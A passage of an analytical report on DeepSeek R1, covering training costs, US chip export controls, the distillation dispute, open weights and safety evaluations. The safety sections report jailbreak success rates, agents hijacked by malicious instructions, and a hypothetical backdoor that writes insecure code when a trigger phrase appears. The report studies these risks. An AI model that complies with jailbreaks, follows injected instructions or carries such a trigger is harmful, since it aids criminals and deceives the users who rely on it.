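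Amodei compares V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". He guesses that the cost of reaching a given ability falls about fourfold a year. He also judges that V3 was only as good as a leading US model would be if trained on half the budget. On those assumptions, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the US models of a year before. DeepSeek's saving was no larger than that, so Amodei concludes V3 was on the expected trend at best.

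The conclusion depends heavily on Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly rate. He also cites his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which leaves out better hardware and more efficient use of it. At that rate, V3 should have cost about 30% as much as the older US models. If "a few $10M's", his figure for Sonnet, means $30 million, V3 cost 19% as much, which would put DeepSeek ahead of the trend. Amodei says the rate has probably risen a lot since 2020, which is likely, but outsiders can't check his Sonnet figure.

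No such comparison is possible for R1 itself, because OpenAI has not published the cost of training o1. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that making R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap", because companies had only just begun to spend on this kind of RL and small amounts of money still produced large gains. Eight months later, DeepSeek disclosed a cost of $294,000, which supports his guess.

### Three views of the export controls

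The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and extended the ban to the H800 a year later. By the time R1 came out, China could no longer legally buy the chips used to train it, and people drew opposite conclusions from this.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently. It also argues that overly broad controls cost US companies sales and do little for US leadership.

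DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had described his company's work in similar terms in July 2024, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more ability from limited resources. One of those designs cut a model's memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. But any company with less money than Google has a reason to economize, with or without export controls. Liang saw the controls as an obstacle, saying that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

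In the same interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. The chip controls did not cause this inefficiency, but it made any shortage of chips more damaging.

Amodei thinks R1 makes the chip controls more important. He expects that building AI smarter than almost all humans will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Greater efficiency lets each chip do more, which makes it more valuable to keep chips from a rival. In his view, the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, since a billion dollars of trade can be hidden. Hiding $100 billion is much harder.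 If China can't get millions of chips, the US and its allies may gain a lasting lead, because AI would help them build better AI. If China can get them, Amodei fears it will put more of its talent and money into military uses and move ahead.

He also denies that scarcity explains DeepSeek's efficiency, because he thinks DeepSeek was not very short of chips. He relies on a report that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s, which would put it within a factor of two or three of the major US companies. The number comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and ChinaTalk describes it as the "best guess" of Dylan Patel, the firm's chief analyst. DeepSeek publicly acknowledged only 10,000 A100s.

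A third view is that R1 came too early to test the controls. Amodei himself thinks DeepSeek's H800s probably reached China before the October 2023 ban. If so, R1 shows what a good team could do under the looser rules of 2022, and the tighter ones would begin to matter only as US companies moved to newer chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes closest to this view. CSIS argues that success depends on preventing both large-scale smuggling and the emergence of a workable alternative to Nvidia's chips from Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. It considers both tasks exceedingly difficult and expects the controls to slow China at best.

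Later evidence can help distinguish these views. If scarcity makes developers more efficient, Chinese developers should reduce the computing power needed for a given ability faster than US developers do. If Amodei is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as training runs grow to need more chips than China can get. On the third view, the lag should also grow, but only in models trained on the chips China could obtain after October 2023, and only if smugglers and Huawei don't make up the shortfall.

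### The distillation dispute

All three views assume that DeepSeek's results were its own. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a method called distillation. If that were true, R1's low cost would partly depend on OpenAI's spending, and chip controls would not block one of the main ways of catching up. DeepSeek's experiments had shown how well distillation works for small models.

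DeepSeek responded in the revised paper that the OpenAI-written answers in the base model's training data came from ordinary web pages, and that it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training. It also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

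These denials don't rule out all use of OpenAI outputs. The denial to the referees covers only reasoning examples, not the 200,000 other samples in R1's fine-tuning data, some of which DeepSeek reused from V3. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it includes OpenAI outputs.

Two outside researchers found DeepSeek's reply broadly credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, who reviewed the Nature paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek's large gains from RL on a base model older than o1 also suggest this. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have copied it directly. Distillation was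 probably not the source of R1's reasoning, though OpenAI's outputs may have helped in other ways.

### Chips since R1

The supply of US chips to China has shrunk since R1. In January 2025 Nvidia could still sell the H20 there, though Amodei wanted it banned. The US government began requiring a licence for it that April and later agreed to allow sales again, but shipments had not resumed by December, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). That month President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its forecasts for the quarter to October 2026 and the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

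Chinese executives disagree about how much this hurts. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted in November 2025 that there would be too much computing power. Liang reportedly told investors in 2026 that computing power explains all the differences between DeepSeek and its US rivals in talent, models and applications. The remark comes from meeting minutes described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were genuine when Zhang wrote. The Lowdown's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* prints extracts from a purported record of the meeting. Both men had a commercial interest in what they said, because Ren sells chips and Liang was raising more than $7 billion.

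Amodei's view in January 2025 was closer to Liang's. Amodei considered Huawei's Ascend AI chips substantially less capable than Nvidia's best, and thought China might not be able to make enough Ascend chips to meet its own demand. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would release four Ascend chips over the next three years, according to Caixin Global, but according to the minutes its main constraint is production capacity.

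The minutes also give a figure for DeepSeek's disputed chip stock: the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. By that count, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 in early 2026, far below the 50,000 reported a year before. The two numbers may be partly compatible, because an H20 is less useful for training than an H100 and might count as only a fraction of a chip. But if the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek had much less computing power than Amodei believed, and his argument that scarcity did not drive its efficiency is much weaker.

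### The gap between the models

R1 came out four months after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 came close to o3 five months after OpenAI previewed it. On reasoning tests, DeepSeek was therefore four to five months behind the first public results from OpenAI, the US leader. Amodei estimated a lag of 7 to 10 months for V3, a general-purpose model.

Estimates for 2026 vary much more. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote in July that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after releases by Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, as the article discloses. In the minutes that Zhang describes, DeepSeek puts itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies. Liang was talking about DeepSeek rather than its Chinese rivals, and he may have had in mind the much larger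 models that US companies can afford to train. A model can also nearly match the leaders on public tests and still be well behind them in other work, as Amodei said of V3 and real-world coding.

None of these estimates shows the steadily growing lag that Amodei's argument implies. He expected rising spending on RL to quickly end the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models. Eighteen months later, Chinese companies were still releasing models near the frontier. The controls seem to have limited China's computing capacity much more than the quality of its best models. Distillation, smuggled chips or the use of data centres abroad could explain part of this. Amodei's larger claim, about AI that needs millions of chips, remains open.

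The idea that scarcity makes developers more efficient has gained some support. According to the minutes, DeepSeek gets comparable results with about a twentieth of its US rivals' computing power. If this means that it matches what they could do 12 to 18 months earlier, DeepSeek would be well ahead of the ordinary trend, which at Amodei's fourfold annual rate would reduce the computing power needed to between a quarter and an eighth. But this is the company's own unconfirmed claim, and distillation would produce the same pattern. A better test would compare the computing power that Chinese and US developers used for models with the same scores, leaving out any model trained on another's outputs.

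### DeepSeek and Huawei

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects to the controls for a different reason. In an April 2026 podcast, transcribed in *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026), he argued that they could lead Chinese developers to design their models for Chinese chips. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, because the best open models might then run better on Chinese hardware than on American hardware. Nvidia would profit from selling to China, but CSIS also identified the risk he describes.

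DeepSeek has been moving in that direction. According to the minutes, it is adapting its models to Huawei's Ascend chips and writing code in its own programming language, TileLang, to depend less on Nvidia's software. This reportedly makes answering users' questions significantly more efficient and lowers performance by only 1 to 2%. Also according to the minutes, Huawei's newest large system is comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price.

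Answering users' questions is an easier job for a new chip than training a leading model, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. The controls would have failed by CSIS's standard if Huawei could make enough chips for DeepSeek to train a frontier model on them. If DeepSeek uses Ascend chips mainly to serve its models and depends on scarce Nvidia hardware for its largest training runs, the controls are still slowing it down.

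## Benefits and risks of publishing R1's weights

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models, along with code for running them. The MIT License allows anyone to use the models commercially, change them, and train other models on their outputs. DeepSeek did not publish its training code or the full training data, so outsiders can study the finished models but can't repeat the training exactly.

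A company that offers a model only through its own servers can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model. DeepSeek can't do any of this with copies of R1 on other people's computers. If DeepSeek took down the files it published, other people would still have copies, and the licence would still let them share those copies. The full model needs a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, but the smallest distilled version runs on a laptop.

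Critics of the release say that criminals can use a model that nobody supervises. They also say that companies and governments take a risk by relying on a Chinese model, even if nobody misuses it.

### Reproduction, peer review and price

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base by running it themselves, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with the base model behind o1.

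Scientific American reported in September 2025 that R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times and was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, DeepSeek added details about its training data and safety. Lewis Tunstall, a referee, welcomed the precedent because it is hard to judge a model's risks when its developer shares little about how it was made. A company could also submit a paper on a closed model, but other researchers could not run the model to check the paper.

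Price matters more to most users. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, describes a cycle in which free weights and low prices attract developers, whose improvements attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the US companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the developer of the coding tool Cursor) used Chinese open models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

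Many US technology companies want open weights to stay legal. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 others signed a joint letter against a ban, and OpenAI signed days later. Some have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Meta has published its own.

### DeepSeek's safety tests

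DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the risk control system, an external filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The filter compares each user message with a list of keywords and sends flagged conversations to DeepSeek-V3, which checks them against 11 written standards. The service can then retract the answer. The downloadable weights do not include this filter.

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labeled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak prompts, instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also ran HarmBench, a public test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

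| Result (%) | R1 without filter | R1 with filter | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe answers | 35.0 | 89.3 | 84.0 | 72.7 |
| Direct questions, unsafe answers | 25.2 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 22.0 |
| Direct questions, refusals | 5.6 | 27.3 | 50.4 | 17.1 |
| Jailbreak prompts, unsafe answers | 85.9 | 4.3 | 12.1 | 30.4 |
| Jailbreak prompts, refusals | 1.9 | 87.3 | 79.8 | 57.3 |

The table compares what an ill-intentioned user can get from each system, rather than the bare models. The scores for o1 and GPT-4o reflect any filters that OpenAI runs, which a user cannot switch off, while R1 can be run without a filter.

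*DeepSeek-R1* rates the unfiltered model's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions and for a version of the test in 50 languages, where R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%. Under jailbreak prompts, however, R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model and also ran without a filter, gave unsafe answers only 36.4% of the time. Something in R1's reasoning training therefore probably made it easier to manipulate, and open weights alone don't explain its weakness.

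DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well is true only of the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9%, the highest rate of the six models tested.

DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which R1 tends to answer when it should refuse. It gives no breakdown by category, but all ten HarmBench scores it reports end in .0, .3 or .7, which suggests that it used 300 questions. HarmBench contains 100 copyright questions. If DeepSeek did use 300 questions, unfiltered R1 failed 195 of them, and at least 95 of those had nothing to do with copyright. R1 also failed 147 more questions than o1, and copyright can account for at most 100 of that difference.

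Copyright better explains the gap between R1 and o1 when only R1's final answers are scored. With the chain of thought hidden, unfiltered R1 scored 58.0%, which would mean 78 more failures than o1, few enough for copyright to explain them all. Much of the remaining gap therefore comes from unsafe material in R1's reasoning, which anyone who runs the weights can read, whereas o1's reasoning is hidden.

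DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to add a similar filter. The filter protects customers of the companies that add it, but doesn't stop someone who wants harmful answers from running the model without it. *DeepSeek-R1* also acknowledges that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in safeguards.

### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published its own tests on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, its May 2025 update (R1-0528) and DeepSeek-V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

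| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models |
| Agent hijacking | Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task |
| Political content | The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
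| Capability | The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance |

The jailbreak result is credible because DeepSeek's own tests of the original R1 gave a similar figure, 85.9%, even though the company had reason to prefer a lower one. The hijacking result is harder to interpret because a twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and because the attacks took place in a simulated environment.

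CAISI also had an interest in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". The comparison put R1 at a particular disadvantage because all four US models came out after it. For the dispute over open weights, the most useful comparison would be with gpt-oss alone, because it was the only US model of the four that people could also download and run without supervision.

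The cost finding no longer held in April 2026, when CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it cheaper than the closest US model on 5 of 7 benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the US frontier, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched US models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that were not public.

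Safety has apparently improved less. In August 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that one DeepSeek model had complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable US models refused nearly all.

### How much harm an open model adds

An unsafe answer does extra harm only if it helps someone do something they could not have done as easily with a search engine, a closed model or another open model. DeepSeek's safety percentages don't measure this. Its test questions cover prejudice, family ethics and professional conduct as well as serious crime, and an answer can break the rules without helping a criminal much.

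Closed models can also be jailbroken. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers 26.2% of the time when tested with DeepSeek's jailbreak prompts. But Anthropic can notice repeated attempts and close the account, whereas a person with R1's weights can keep trying in private or retrain the model to comply with harmful requests. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that better reasoning makes the model's dangerous plans more practical, so missing safeguards become riskier as reasoning improves.

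The best evidence of real harm concerns hacking. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attackers used an open-source tool for testing network security, made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use such models in serious attacks, though the attackers might have succeeded without DeepSeek's by using a different open model or getting round a closed model's safeguards.

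In the committee's other, more worrying example, a US developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits without human help. Its ability at this was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, a US model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committee, a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove the Zhipu model's safeguards.

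When a US company holds back a dangerous model, software makers gain time to fix the weaknesses the model can find. That time runs out when someone publishes an open model of the same ability. Software makers would have about eight months by CAISI's general estimate, but only five in the committee's example. The case for restricting new open models with strong hacking skills is therefore much stronger than the case for restricting R1 was.

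R1 probably adds little risk now, since anyone who can download it can also download stronger models. Its larger effect may have been to encourage other developers to publish their weights. NIST credits R1 with driving the adoption of Chinese models, and Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* that open releases have continued since. But Alibaba and Meta were publishing weights before R1, so many of the later models would probably have appeared anyway.

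### Data, censorship and dependence

National-security critics often confuse DeepSeek's app with R1's weights. The House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) alleges that the app sends users' data to China. A hospital that runs R1 on its own computers doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need to send DeepSeek any data.

Governments first acted against the app. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In February, Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. These measures address the risk to users' data but do nothing to prevent misuse of the weights, which come without the app's filter.

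Censorship affects both versions, because at least some of it is in the weights. CAISI found that V3.1's answers agreed with 5% of Chinese Communist Party narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for US models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). In a later CAISI comparison, R1-0528's answers agreed with about 26% in Chinese. A company that uses R1 to write code may never notice the bias, but a school or news service might. Anyone with the weights can measure it and try to train it away, which is much harder with a closed model.

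Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to assess. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. For example, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appears in the request. Outsiders can run unlimited tests on open weights, but they can't try every phrase. NIST's main findings on DeepSeek do not include a trigger of this kind. The same worry applies to any model with secret training data, including closed US models, which outsiders can examine even less.

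The committee's main concern is dependence on Chinese models. It compares them to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which US carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. It argues that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a developer can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. It also notes that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

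The comparison is weaker for R1 than for telephone networks. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model or change its licence, so a company that builds on R1 can keep it for as long as it likes. The company might lose access to the next model, and switching to a rival would then take time and money. Customers of closed US models face a more immediate risk. On 12 June 2026 the US government put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls, which it later removed, according to NCUSCR's *Open or Closed*. On 13 June Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware, according to Lawfare.

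### Restrictions in Washington and Beijing

Export controls work poorly on weights that are already public. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of advanced model weights, but exempted published ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reasoning that the economic and social benefits of free publication "currently outweigh the risks". The department abandoned the rule that May. US export law could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing a model in China anyway. Just Security argues that controls on open models would not fully contain them and could reduce American influence, and that developers should instead decide how to release each model based on its risks.

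US politicians have turned to restricting who may use Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The investigators reviewed documents from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash and received classified briefings. They concluded that Chinese open models are already widely used across the US economy, that much of this use is hard to track, and that no US open model competes on both price and performance.

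According to Smalley's summary, the report's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The report also recommends that companies list the AI components in their products, and that the government systematically test Chinese models and support American open ones. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote US open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

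These proposals address dependence better than misuse. A ban on federal use would keep a Chinese model out of a government contractor's software, but criminals could still download the model. An American open model of equal ability would reduce reliance on China, but criminals could use that as well.

China may do more to limit the supply of open models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026).

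On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. They would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when foreigners use Chinese models through apps, websites or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and said most AI technologies could still be exported freely. The strictest category would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

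Observers disagree about how much would change. CNAS, in "A Closing Door on Open Weights?", sees the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. The Straits Times' "No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)" (2026) argues that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply, but is not doing so now. The effect will depend on how readily the ministry grants licences for the strongest models.

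The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so R1 would remain available. The draft makes the committees' warning more plausible for foreign companies that depend on new Chinese models. It could also help reduce misuse, because Beijing also wants to keep dangerous hacking tools from spreading and can stop a Chinese developer before it publishes the weights.
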